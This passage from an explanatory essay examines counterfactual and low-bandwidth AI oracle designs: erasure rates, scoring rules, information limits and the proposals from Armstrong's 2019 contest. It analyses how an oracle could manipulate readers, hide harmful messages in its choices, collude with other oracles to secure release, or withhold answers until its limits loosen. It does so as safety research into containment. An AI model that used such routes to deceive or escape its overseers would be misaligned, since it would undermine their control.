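where *k*₁ is the cost per patient without a score and *k*₂(*n*) is the cost per patient with a score fitted to *n* cases.

They apply this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin makes pre-eclampsia less likely. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best group size is 10,271, or about 2.6%. A second method with weaker assumptions gives 13,313, or 3.3%. The expected number of cases is almost the same for both sizes (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They had to use synthetic data for part of the calculation because the original patient records aren't public.

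Two of their results should carry over to an oracle whose forecasts improve at a similar pace. If the squared error of the score falls in proportion to 1/*n*, the best *n* grows with the square root of *N*, so four times as many questions would call for only twice as many erasures, and the best erasure rate would halve. They also advise erring towards setting aside too many cases, because the resulting loss grows at most in proportion to the number set aside, while the loss from setting aside too few can grow much faster.

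They warn against learning from patients who received a score but went untreated, which a hospital might do to avoid withholding any scores. Those patients aren't a random sample, because their doctors had reasons for not treating them. An oracle's operators would face the same problem if they graded the answers that people read and then ignored.

The medical calculation leaves out one consideration that matters for an oracle. A risk score has no interest in what doctors do with it, whereas an oracle built to maximise reward would respond to any source of reward that its designers had overlooked. The honest answer's advantage is proportional to *p*, so a lower rate makes it easier for something else to outweigh it. Suppose an overlooked incentive pays the oracle a small amount *k* for each unit by which it raises its answer above the honest value. If it raises the answer by *d*, its expected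 gain under squared error is

*kd* − *pd*²,

which is largest at *d* = *k*/(2*p*). With *k* = 0.001 and answers that are probabilities, the oracle would exaggerate by half a percentage point at an erasure rate of 10%, by 5 points at 1%, and by 50 points at 0.1%. The flaw is the same size in all three cases.

If release is worth 1,000 to the oracle and an honest answer is worth 1 when scored, the designers must keep the chance that a message earns the reward for release below *p*/1,000, which is one in 100,000 at a 1% erasure rate and one in a million at 0.1%. Multiplying the usual score by 1/*p* would restore the honest answer's advantage over a small fixed incentive, but it wouldn't solve the problem of release, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume brings the highest possible reward. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* adds that an untrained system might produce an escape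 message by accident if erasures were so rare that learning took about as long as such an accident. Another replies that the chance of producing a working escape message at random is infinitesimal, and that nothing in the training pushes towards one.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a version that always shows people the oracle's answer. The oracle chooses that answer using a model of a world in which everyone sees a blank screen instead. But nobody in the real world ever faces a blank screen, so the oracle must predict a reaction that its records don't contain. Random erasures would supply those records, and Holtman classes them as a kind of exploration, an action taken to gain information. Holtman also suggests a partial substitute for erasures, which is to look at earlier occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question. An answer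 about wheat harvests should tell depositors as little about their bank as a blank screen would. Without any real erasures, though, the grader can never check the oracle's forecasts of the blank-screen world against an actual outcome, so mistakes in the model could go unnoticed.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small example to show how a counterfactual oracle's answers relate to what happens when people read them. They invented 26 companies and gave company number *i* a profit of 26 − *i* if nobody sees the forecast, so that profits run from 25 down to 0. If people do see the forecast, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes

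0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast).

The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It receives a company's identity and outputs a predicted profit. It learns only from erased rounds.

Company 20 would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast, and the trained oracle predicts 6. When people read that forecast, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low by 1.8. A self-confirming forecast satisfies *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which gives *o* = 10.5. An oracle that learned from read rounds would move towards this forecast. After it announced 6, the profit would be 7.8. After it announced 7.8, the profit would be 8.88, and so on, approaching 10.5.

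The network's squared error in erased rounds falls to zero. This is easy to achieve because the unread profits contain no randomness and there are only 26 of them to memorise. The error in read rounds levels off above zero however long the training lasts, because the network never receives the outcomes of those rounds. Each profit in a read round ends up 30% above the forecast, so if every company comes up equally often, the average squared error is about 19. That corresponds to a typical miss of 4.4 on profits between 0 and 25.

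The experiment confirms the algebra and clearly shows the gap between the two kinds of round. It provides little evidence about safety, because the network couldn't have manipulated anyone and a manipulator would have nothing to gain from any answer in the invented market. The profits are not random, so there is no variance to reduce, and each company has only one self-confirming forecast. Armstrong's later toy world is a harder test of the same idea, with noisy outcomes, two fixed points and a hidden cheat.

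### An accurate answer about a different world

Heitzig objects to any question that tells an oracle to assume its answer will be deleted or will have no effect. Someone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the answer, so that assumption is false. Whenever the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the oracle describes a situation that won't occur. The objection applies to this design. With the 26 companies, for example, an investor who takes the forecast of 6 literally will be wrong by 1.8, and the oracle won't correct the error because it isn't rewarded for doing so.

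How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Holtman observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies. "If nobody acts, the dam will fail in March" is useful because somebody will act. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a medical case in which a self-confirming answer would be worse. A patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. A self-confirming score might settle at 30%, because doctors who read it would treat the patient just enough to bring the risk to 30%. That treatment would be milder than the patient's untreated risk warrants. The 50% score is more useful to the doctors, although it will no longer be true once they respond to it.

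The founder in Heitzig's example, by contrast, wants to know whether her startup will succeed when investors have read the forecast. The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody had read it. She could adjust that prediction if she knew how investors react. In the 26-company market, anyone can do this by multiplying by 1.3, but for real markets no such formula is given.

### A version without rewards

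The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward at all, or whether a system that merely continues a sequence would do. Armstrong's post of May 2019 concludes that the reward is unnecessary. The system receives a series of observations and must predict the next one. From time to time the operators erase its prediction, and they mark this by adding a special erasure message to the record before the next observation arrives. The record also contains all earlier predictions and erasure messages. To forecast the next observation *x*, the system always estimates

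P(*x* | record so far, followed by the erasure message),

whether or not an erasure is going to happen. The no-influence condition has the same form as before. Given the record and the erasure message, *x* must have the same probabilities whichever prediction the system made. If the system receives no explicit message but has a causal model of the world, it can take erasure as an assumption within the model.

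Armstrong finds the counterfactual oracle's forecast easier to interpret than that of an ordinary sequence predictor whose output people can read. The counterfactual forecast estimates what would have happened if nobody had seen it, so it doesn't have to account for its own effects. The ordinary predictor has to output a number that will be correct once it has been announced, and users have no idea where that number might lie unless they understand the world very well.

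Armstrong also suggests measuring influence by asking the system for its forecast with the erasure message and again without it. The difference indicates how manipulative the prediction could be. For company 20, the forecasts are 6 and 10.5, a difference of 4.5. When people read the forecast of 6, the profit moves by only 1.8. The difference between the forecasts is larger because it measures the effect of announcing 10.5, the self-confirming forecast.

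The difference can be zero even when announcements affect the profit. If the market's rule were 0.4 times the unread profit plus 0.6 times the forecast, both forecasts for company 20 would be 6, but an announcement of 10 would still raise the profit to 8.4. The comparison detects the influence of one particular announcement and can miss the influence of others. It also requires the operators to run the self-confirming predictor that the design was meant to replace.

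Erasures allow a direct measurement that doesn't depend on the system's own forecasts. Since a random draw decides which answers people read, any systematic difference between outcomes in read rounds and outcomes in erased rounds must come from the reading. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how much data a similar test needs. They assign yes-or-no predictions to cases at random, wait for the outcomes, and check whether cases with a "yes" prediction turn out differently from cases with a "no". The approximate number of cases required in each group is

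3.841 × *s*(2 − *s*) / (2*d*²),

where *s* is the sum of the two groups' outcome probabilities, *d* is the difference between them, and 3.841 is the threshold for a conventional 5% significance test. If the prediction moves the chance of an event from 30% to 70%, 12 cases per group are enough. A move from 50% to 60% takes about 190, and a move from 50% to 51% takes about 19,200. These are minimum figures. At exactly that size the expected difference only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss it about half the time.

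With 10,000 questions and an erasure rate of 1%, an oracle's operators would compare 100 erased rounds with 9,900 read ones. For events with a chance near 50%, the two groups would have to differ by about 10 percentage points to pass the same test. Raising the erasure rate to 10% would lower that to about 3 points. This comparison is easier on users than Gower-Winter and Krempl's procedure because it withholds some forecasts but never gives anyone a random one.

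Both tests compare averages, so they can miss effects that run in opposite directions. If an oracle's forecasts made bank runs more likely and traffic jams less likely, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Gower-Winter and Krempl simplify their method by assuming that a prediction has the same effect in every case. Operators who can't assume that would have to sort their questions by subject and test each group separately, with fewer erased rounds in each.

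## The low-bandwidth oracle: choosing from a short list of safe answers

A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose its answers from a short list that people wrote beforehand. Erasure removes an oracle's reason to manipulate its readers, but a low-bandwidth oracle may still have that reason, and people read every answer it gives. Its motives matter much less if every answer on the list would be harmless to give.

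Armstrong's first version, from 2016, was the "confirmed selective oracle". An investor gives the oracle a list of 1,000 stocks and asks which will rise most over the coming year. The oracle names one, and a year later the operators enter that stock's actual rank among the 1,000. The oracle's only goal is to make that number as small as possible, so nobody has to define truth or accuracy for it.

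That goal is dangerous in itself, since an oracle that escaped could enter a 1 without picking any stock. Armstrong therefore required that the oracle have no other channel, that it be unable to ask for clarification, and that people observe it as little as possible. The operators must also reset it completely between questions, and it must not share a lasting goal with its copies. He also warned that if naming one of the stocks would lead to the oracle's release, the oracle would name that stock.

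### How much a choice can carry

Choosing one item from a list of *n* conveys log₂ *n* bits of information. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice among 32 items carries five, and a choice among 1,024 carries ten. The length of the items makes no difference, even if each is a 500-page plan, because the oracle didn't write the plans and can only choose one. A text box limited to ten letters and digits would let it send almost 60 bits.

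In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) explains the limit with an analogy from cryptography. The oracle has to pass a secret key, instead of a persuasive message, to an eavesdropper who hears everything its user hears. If the key is longer than any answer the oracle can give, the oracle cannot pass it on in one episode. The user should therefore estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and keep the list well below the size that could express it. A list is also better than a short text box because most short strings are gibberish and would waste the limited number of possible answers.

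### Scoring a choice by its rank

If |*L*| is the number of items on the list and *r*(*o*) is the final rank of the item the oracle named, Armstrong suggests the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1).

The best of 1,000 stocks earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the tenth earns 990/999, or 0.991. For users who care mainly about first place, he offers 1/*r*(*o*) instead. The two formulas can favour different stocks:

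| Stock | Final rank | Average reward, first formula | Average reward, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100th for certain | 0.901 | 0.010 |
| Risky | 1st or 500th, equally likely | 0.750 | 0.501 |

The first formula leads the oracle to name the steady stock, and the second the risky one. Neither necessarily picks the stock with the largest expected gain, because both use ranks, which don't show how far apart the gains are. An investor who wants that stock can base the score on the gain itself.

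The reward can be any function of the answer and later events, including a person's verdict. Armstrong sees this as a way to pursue "I'll know it works when I see it" goals, since a capable oracle could predict what the person will like. An oracle might normally persuade a human judge, but here it can do so only through the item it names.

### When naming an item makes it win

People read the answer before the outcome arrives, so the oracle can again make its own prediction come true. Let φ stand for giving no answer. The top answer is the item with the highest E(*R*(*o*) | φ), its expected reward if nobody hears an answer. The oracle actually chooses the item with the highest E(*R*(*o*) | *o*), its expected reward if people hear it named. Armstrong calls a question top-answer-preserving if both calculations select the same item.

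Earthquake questions suit this design because the oracle's answer doesn't affect whether the earthquake happens, though people may evacuate after hearing it. In 2019 Armstrong's *Contest* offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle. One entry was to ask whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area within a given period. The oracle gets no reward for "no", while "yes" earns it 1/*p* − 1 if the earthquake comes and −1 if it doesn't, where *p* is a threshold that the operators choose. If the oracle thinks the chance is *q*, its expected reward for "yes" is *q*/*p* − 1, which is positive only when *q* is greater than *p*. With a threshold of 20%, a correct "yes" earns 4, so an oracle that puts the chance at 30% expects 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5 and says "yes".

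Another version of Armstrong's 26-company market fails the test. The companies are lettered A to Z, with average profits again falling by 1 from each to the next, but the network now sees a list of 14 of them and names the one it expects to be most profitable. Naming a company in an even-numbered position (counting A as zero) adds 10 to its profit, while naming any other subtracts 10. Suppose B is the most profitable odd-numbered company on the list and E is the most profitable even-numbered one. If the network says nothing, B makes 22 on average and E makes 19. Naming B would lower its average profit to 12, while naming E would raise its average to 29. The best policy is therefore to name E, which is the right answer only because the network named it. The network picked winners less often here than in a market unaffected by its answers, which Armstrong attributes to the more complicated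 rule it had to learn.

An oracle's answer can affect the outcome without changing which answer is best. If a small investor quietly buys whichever stock the oracle names, being named gives any stock about the same slight advantage, so the best stock is still the best choice. One of Armstrong's sample entries for the contest says that the programmer will invest "discreetly" for this reason. But if thousands of people buy the named stock, naming a tiny company could raise its price enough for it to outperform all the others.

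The condition also rules out most questions whose answers could get the oracle released. An item that would lead to release earns the highest reward once named, so a question that lists one fails the test unless that item was already the top answer. Nobody can fully apply the test without knowing how the world would respond to each item. Operators have to judge from the subject matter whether a question passes, which is much easier for earthquakes than for share prices.

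### A random rival for each research project

To rank 1,000 research projects, a funder would have to pay for all of them. Armstrong's cheaper method is to fund only the project the oracle picks and another drawn at random from the list, then reward the oracle if judges think its pick did better. If the projects have a definite order of merit, the project in place *r* beats |*L*| − *r* of the other |*L*| − 1, so it wins the comparison with probability (|*L*| − *r*)/(|*L*| − 1), which is the same as the first rank formula.

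*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* names two joint winners for the low-bandwidth design. In the entry by one of them, William_S, which uses the same method, people list possible lines of criticism of a plan for building safe AI, and the oracle picks one. They spend equal time on that line and on a random one, and reward the oracle if its pick proves more useful.

This design is weak because the judges may know which project the oracle chose. They could favour it, and its staff might work harder, so a capable oracle would take both effects into account when choosing. Another entry in *Contest* tries to prevent this by keeping the choice secret. The oracle ranks a million experiments, and a program draws three at random. People run the three without seeing the ranking, and experts rank the results. The oracle scores only if its order for those three matches the experts' order. The program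 then reveals the oracle's ten highest-ranked experiments in scrambled order.

This removes the bias but creates a worse problem. A choice of ten items from a million can carry about 177 bits. The chance that any of the ten is among the three tested is about one in 33,000, so the oracle could fill the list with almost anything at little risk to its score. Revealing only its top choice would reduce the message to 20 bits, but the oracle would have even less reason to choose honestly.

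Language models can already make useful choices between research ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a paper-search tool that judged which of two AI research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. It was right for 77% of 1,585 pairs, while frontier models without the fine-tuning, such as o3, did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes much smaller models trained for a similar task, to help researchers shortlist ideas before testing them. If 77% accuracy held for every pair, the best of 1,024 ideas would survive ten knockout rounds about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random draw. The questions in both papers are top-answer-preserving, because the experiments were already finished when the models chose.

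### Why each part needs its own grade

Suppose the operators trust lists of up to 32 items but have 1,024 projects to choose from. They could arrange the projects in a 32-by-32 grid, then ask one oracle for the row and another for the column. Each answer carries five bits, so the two together can identify any of the 1,024 projects. But they can also convey any ten-bit message, including a harmful one that neither oracle could send alone.

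Armstrong illustrates the danger with 100 doors, one hiding a prize and the rest hiding traps, and supposes that the shortest harmful message is six bits long. A single oracle choosing a door could send that message. The user instead asks two oracles for one digit each, which limits each to about 3.3 bits. But she can't open a door until she has both digits, so neither oracle has received its reward when the second one answers. If each can work out what the other would do, they can send three bits each and both collect the reward for release.

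The remedy is to grade the first answer before asking for the second. Armstrong changes the puzzle so that there are ten doors with ten more behind each, and a painted sign behind the correct first door. The user asks for the first door, walks through it, sees the sign and rewards the oracle. That oracle would lose its reward and gain nothing by giving half of a harmful message, so it answers honestly. The second oracle then has no half-finished message to complete.

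To grade the choice of a row in the research grid, a funder would need separate evidence about rows, which real questions rarely provide. The funder could perhaps get it by making each row a field of research and comparing a few projects from different fields. Each stage also takes time. Choosing one project from a million takes four choices among 32, since 32⁴ is 1,048,576. If each grade takes a year, the final answer is known only after three years.

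Grading between questions gives full protection only if the oracle places no value on later episodes. Armstrong also considers an oracle that values them very slightly. He recommends shorter lists and questions with one clear winner, so that the oracle loses a lot of reward by departing from the honest answer. The first rank formula penalizes such departures too little. An oracle that knows the final order of 1,000 stocks would lose only 15/999, or 1.5%, of the full reward by naming the 16th instead of the first. It could therefore send four bits in every answer by choosing among the top 16. With 1/*r*, it would lose 94% of the reward by naming the 16th.

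### Adding erasure to a chain of short answers

An entry in *Contest* proposes a way to get a long answer without waiting for a grade at every step. The operators ask a series of oracles for advice on building a better processor, and each picks one item from a short list. At each step there is a small chance that the program erases the oracle's answer, replaces it with a random item from the list, and ends the chain. When this happens, the operators try to build a processor from the advice so far and measure how well it works. If no answer is erased, they get the whole series, and no oracle receives a reward.

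The entry pays an oracle the measured result if the random item matches its own answer, and minus infinity otherwise. Taken literally, that rule doesn't work. On any list with more than one item, every answer has some chance of a mismatch, so every answer has an expected reward of minus infinity and the oracle has no reason to prefer one to another. A finite constant *c* repairs it. Given an erasure, the expected reward for answer *o* from a list of *n* items is

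E(*R*(*o*) | people follow *o*)/*n* + *c*(1 − 1/*n*).

The second term is the same for every answer, so the oracle does best by naming the item that would work best if people followed it.

The chance that a chain of 100 steps finishes is 0.99¹⁰⁰ at an erasure rate of 1%, and 0.999¹⁰⁰ at a rate of 0.1%. The table also shows how often an erased answer would match the random item, for lists of 32:

| Erasure rate per step | Chains that finish all 100 steps | Chains that an erasure stops | Matches in 1,000 chains |
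|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 63.4% | about 20 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 9.5% | about 3 |

At the lower rate, nine in ten chains deliver a full 500-bit answer. But an honest answer has a weight of just 1 in 32,000 in each oracle's expected reward, because it counts only if an erasure happens and the random item matches. Even a small overlooked incentive could therefore outweigh it.

The entry says that adding erasure makes no single oracle safer, but that the combined answer is much safer than an equally long one from a single oracle. That is plausible if each oracle cares only about its own episode, because none gains from the effect of the finished series. But the safety no longer comes from keeping the answer short, and 500 bits could hold a harmful message if the oracles had some reason to cooperate. Quality also suffers, because each oracle is rewarded only if the chain stops at its own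 step, so it gives the advice that works best as the last step. A good design may need early steps that make sense only once later ones are in place, and no oracle in the chain has a reason to suggest them.

### Knowing that a list is safe

Every version of the design depends on estimating the length of the shortest harmful message, and nobody knows how to do that. Armstrong observes that it could be tiny if the oracle's box is easy to hack, or enormous if the oracle has to convince a large group of sceptical outsiders who each hold a veto. In his simulation, restricting the oracle's answers to whole numbers happened to exclude the cheating answer, but using finer steps allowed it.

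Counting bits can also mislead, because a short answer can have large consequences. One participant in *Contest* suggested asking the oracle whether to release another AI system that its makers believe to be safe. The list contains only "yes" and "no", but a wrong "yes" could be catastrophic. The reply warned against letting the oracle "control you with a single bit."

Harmless items can also combine into something harmful. Another entry lists the chemical elements and many compounds, and lets the oracle choose up to seven as ingredients, with percentages. The operators use them to develop a new material, auction the patent, and reward the oracle according to the price. A commenter pointed out that the oracle could propose something so obviously dangerous that governments would bid against one another to keep others from getting it.

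An oracle can also do harm by not choosing an item. The participant cousin_it imagines an oracle choosing from a list of policies when a hostile AI is about to emerge, and one of the policies would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle its maximum reward after taking over, the oracle will recommend a different policy. This could happen even if every policy on the list looked sensible to the people who wrote it.

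Asking whether the people who wrote the list would let an opponent choose from it is a better test than counting bits. Suppose each item independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to disaster when named. A random choice carries a risk of 0.01%. An oracle that can recognise a disastrous item, and gains by naming it, will name one whenever the list contains one, so the risk rises to 0.3% for 32 items, 9.7% for 1,024, and close to certainty for a million. People can examine 32 items and decide what they would do after hearing each. They can't examine every possible answer in the contest's other winning low-bandwidth entry, Wei Dai's proposal that the oracle name a place on Earth to search for evidence of a serious crime. Dividing the planet's surface into squares ten metres across gives about five trillion possible answers, or 42 bits, even if the oracle doesn't say where in the square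 to look.

One entry proposes asking the oracle how few bits a malevolent oracle would need to cause significant harm. The grader could not score the answer, because no later event would reveal the right number. An oracle whose goals favored a longer list would also have a strong incentive to overstate the number.

Another entry limits how strongly the oracle can favour any item. The oracle assigns each item a probability, a simple program checks that none exceeds *c* times its default value, and a random draw selects the answer. With 1,000 equally weighted stocks and *c* = 8, no stock can have a probability above 0.8%. An honest oracle does best by spreading its choice evenly over its top 125 stocks. If it knows the final order, their average rank is 63, and the average reward under the first formula is still 0.94. A single disastrous item would be drawn at most 0.8% of the time, whereas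 without the limit the oracle could choose it every time. Over 100 questions with one such item on each list, however, the chance of drawing at least one could reach 55%. According to the entry, raising *c* step by step until the oracle answers is also risky, because an oracle that cooperates with itself across episodes could refuse to answer until the limit was too high to be useful.

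## Which questions such an oracle can answer

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, so its users don't have to restrict it to a short list of answers, and it could reply with a number or a whole book. The grader does limit the questions, because it can score an answer only if the users have specified in advance which outcome to measure, the outcome arrives before the episode ends, and a program can record it.

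Many interesting questions fail this test. After the first entries to *Contest* arrived, Armstrong added a rule that each entry must state how long the episode lasts and how the grader calculates the outcome. One participant wanted to ask for the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of alien life in such a large and old universe. The participant expected a false answer to match reality less and less well over time, but the grader needs a set date for judging the answer. The same participant wanted to ask for the first self-replicating molecule on Earth, because a laboratory could check the answer. But a laboratory test showing that a molecule copies itself wouldn't establish that it was the first to do so.

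Another entry uses questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, because it already has many suitable ones. The oracle receives every question that the site will settle before a chosen date. If an erasure happens, the oracle earns the points its predictions would have won on the site.

Outcomes can be years away. In one entry, the oracle is asked which of several prison companies will do best at preventing reoffending. It is scored after eight years, based on the prisoners released during the first four. If a counterfactual oracle had episodes that long, people would still get most of its answers immediately, because the grader waits for the outcome only after an erasure. But they would have to use those answers for eight years before seeing the first grade.

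### Outcomes that people have to bring about

Some outcomes exist only if somebody produces them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, people test the treatment and the grader receives the result. The oracle is then predicting how that test would turn out.

Running trials only for questions whose answers are erased makes expensive questions affordable. A hospital that asks about 1,000 treatments at an erasure rate of 1% should expect to run about ten trials. If each trial costs $5 million, the average cost per question is $50,000. But the hospital must run those trials without a forecast of whether they are worthwhile, and some may be trials that no ethics board would allow.

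The hospital also has to run the trials it promised. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of passing its trial, but the hospital runs only half of the promised trials, and the grader records every missing trial as a failure. The oracle's best answer is then 30%. A doctor who reads that answer will greatly underestimate the treatment, even though the oracle has correctly predicted what the grader will record.

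The question therefore includes what people do after an erasure. In one of Armstrong's sample entries, about Google's share price in a month, the programmers promise not to ask the same oracle or any other again during that month. Otherwise, investors might read a second oracle's forecast and move the price that the first oracle is predicting.

Another entry fails because the oracle would get the same reward whatever it answered. The entry proposes commissioning a book to raise public support for research on extending human life, and asking the oracle to predict the text. The reward would depend on the book's sales or on how far public opinion shifts. But after an erasure nobody reads the oracle's version, so any sales are of the human author's book. Testing how well the oracle's version sells would mean letting people read it, which the design forbids in the rounds used for grading.

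### Predicting work that people would have done

The book question works if the grader scores the oracle's text by its similarity to the commissioned book. The oracle then predicts work that people would have done without it. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle were of this kind. Armstrong gave the $350 prize for that design to Wei Dai for any one of several entries.

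In one of those entries, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period. After an erasure, the forum's members write and vote as usual without seeing the prediction, so the oracle can't influence their votes. A machine learning model then grades the prediction by comparing it with the posts that received the most votes. If there is no erasure, researchers can read the predicted posts without spending the time to write them. Dai considered this safe because the posts would resemble what the researchers would have written anyway.

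Dai warned that the oracle might write text that attacks the model that measures similarity, and suggested a simpler measure if that model proved insecure. Another participant, Chris Leong, asked what would happen if a different AI had written some of the future posts to manipulate people. Dai proposed predicting a private forum within a research team instead.

Even a secure similarity score can reward the wrong text. Suppose the top post is equally likely to be A or B. The grader represents texts as points in space and penalises the squared distance between them. If A and B are one unit apart, predicting A has an expected penalty of 0.5, while predicting a text halfway between them has a penalty of 0.25. The oracle therefore does best by writing a blend that nobody would have written and may make no sense. The grader could avoid this by asking for the probabilities of several complete texts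 and applying a proper scoring rule to them.

In Dai's broader version, "Plagiarize the future", users ask the oracle for articles from any future newspaper, journal or blog. The articles could give early warning of disasters, but Dai pointed out that the oracle would miss any disaster severe enough to disable it or its grader. If such a disaster happens in 5% of possible futures, the grader can score only the other 95%. The oracle is not rewarded for describing the rest, so its readers might feel safer than they are.

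An oracle's prediction can also be used in place of people's judgement. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 randomly selected citizens to hear evidence on abortion and other issues over many meetings, and then vote. In one entry, the oracle predicts such a vote and is penalised for every vote it gets wrong. The result is presented as a forecast of what a society would decide if it had time to think, not as superhuman wisdom.

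### Giving the human some help

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way for the oracle to predict better work than people could do alone. His entry builds on iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's plan for training a model to imitate a person who has the model's help. As the model improves, the person it imitates can do better work.

Suppose someone asks the oracle *M* a question *Q*. After an erasure, a person answers *Q* without seeing the oracle's answer, but may put other, smaller questions to the oracle. Each of those has its own chance of erasure, and the operators handle it in the same way. The oracle's loss on the main question is

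*L* = *d*(*H*(*Q* | *M*), *M*(*Q*)),

where *H*(*Q* | *M*) is the person's answer with the oracle's help and *d* is an automatic measure of the distance between two texts. This requires little human work. With five subquestions per question and an erasure rate of 1%, the person answering an erased main question gets help with nearly all the subquestions. On average, people have to write only about 1.05 answers in total.

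Dai doubted it was safe to let the person read the oracle's answers to subquestions, because the oracle might shape them to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that an oracle that optimizes only for its current question would have no reason to do this, while one that optimizes for more would cause trouble in any design. Hubinger proposed a stricter rule that rewards the oracle only if its answers to every subquestion are also erased, so that nobody reads any of its answers before they are graded.

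The stricter rule requires erasures that would rarely coincide. With independent erasures at a rate of 1%, a main question and five subquestions would all have erasures only once in a trillion tries. Dai's more basic objection was that, without any help from the oracle, people would have to answer the whole tree of questions themselves, and the tree grows exponentially. If each question leads to five more, ten levels of subquestions bring the total to about 12 million. At an hour each, that is roughly 6,100 years of full-time work. People would run out of resources long before finishing, so the oracle would have no finished answer to predict. Dai thought it would make more sense to predict what people would write if they simply thought about the question for a while.

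Hubinger accepted the point and went back to his original rule, provided the oracle cares only about its score on the current answer. Different runs of the oracle might still cooperate to make people predictable, so he proposed subtracting from each answer's loss the average loss on the other erased answers in the same tree. The losses then add up to zero, so the runs can't all gain together. But he noted that the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer being graded, so it would have no effect under gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss. His reply requires a way to choose what the oracle cares about, and he didn't claim to have one.

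Another participant found a flaw that remains even if the oracle minimises exactly the intended loss. The oracle could answer every question with the same message, written to persuade the reader to repeat it. A person who read the message in reply to a subquestion would then give it as their own answer to the main question, where it would perfectly match the oracle's hidden answer. Each copy is an accurate prediction given the others, so this is another self-confirming prediction. It is possible because the person reads some of the oracle's answers before the grader scores the main one.

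### A human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano had already proposed using predictions of human judgement to supervise machines. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that has a very small chance, such as 0.001%, of consulting a person about each decision. Before each decision, it predicts what the person would say if consulted, and it acts on that prediction whether or not it consults them. Dai points out that this is the counterfactual oracle applied to imitating people.

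A system that made ten million decisions would consult a person about 100 times. The person could spend hours on each case, and the machine would predict the result of that deliberation even if it had to act within a second. Christiano keeps the real consultations so that the prediction refers to an actual experiment. They also provide training data and keep the supervisors in practice, although a system that understood people well might need very few consultations.

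The system acts on its prediction even when it does consult someone, who may respond long afterwards. To preserve the no-influence condition, that person would have to judge the original situation without seeing what the system did. Otherwise, the result could persuade them to give the approval that the system had predicted.

Christiano argues that if the predictor is good, any failure is either a prediction error or something that human supervision would also have allowed. That is reassuring only where human supervision works well. Dai's contest entry "Superintelligent Agents" goes further by asking the oracle what a committee would recommend doing next and then carrying out the recommendation. The oracle only makes predictions, but the whole system acts in the world, and no person has to approve an action before it happens.

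### When the answer describes the wrong world

Armstrong warned entrants that a counterfactual oracle's answer might mean nothing real to them because it is "about another world, that we don't inhabit". Heitzig raises the same objection to questions that assume an unread answer, and adds that the reader was never in that other world, because anyone who asks a question already knows they will read the answer. This addition is mistaken if some answers really are erased. When people ask, there is then perhaps a 1% chance that nobody will ever see the answer, and the oracle describes what would happen in that case. The first objection still applies to the other 99% of cases, in which the answer is read.

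The size of the error depends on the question. If *m* is the counterfactual forecast and μ(*m*) is the average outcome once people have read it, the outcome will differ from the forecast by μ(*m*) − *m* on average. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives an example of each extreme. Predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit, but a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent can ruin it.

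An earthquake, like the comet, will happen whether or not anyone reads the forecast, so people's reactions to the forecast add no error. But the wording of the question still matters. If the user asks how many people the earthquake will kill, the oracle gives the number who would die without its warning, and an evacuation could make the true number much lower. Few readers would complain about that error, since the number gives them a reason to evacuate.

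Questions about bank runs are much harder. Suppose a bank has a 25% chance of a run if nobody hears a forecast. If newspapers print that figure, enough depositors may panic to raise the chance to 90%. If only the central bank reads it, an emergency loan might reduce the chance to 5%. The forecast is wrong in both cases, though it was still useful to the central bank. Erasure removes the oracle's motive for starting a panic, but publishing an honest answer could still start one.

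Merton observes that after a rumour causes a bank to collapse, the prophet will cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. A grader that scored published forecasts would also score the prediction as correct. A grader that scores only erased forecasts would mark it down, because Merton's bank would have survived for years without the rumour.

The main defence of the counterfactual answer is that its meaning is clear. The 25% is the chance of a run if nobody hears a forecast, and erased rounds can test whether such figures are accurate. The answer does not affect the outcome it describes, whereas in the earlier newspaper example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% could each have confirmed themselves. The premise that nobody reads the answer may be false, but such premises are often useful, as when a doctor tells a patient what will happen without treatment.

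Readers can also ask a follow-up question. In Dai's entry "Debate prep", a political candidate reads the oracle's prediction of a future debate, prepares for it, and asks again. The second prediction takes that preparation into account. In the 26-company market, if someone asked again about company 20 after investors had read the forecast of 6, the oracle would answer 7.8, because investors would have seen only the first forecast if the second were erased. The second answer is correct for a reader who keeps it private, but publishing it would change the profit again. A follow-up can't help the bank if the first answer has already frightened its depositors.

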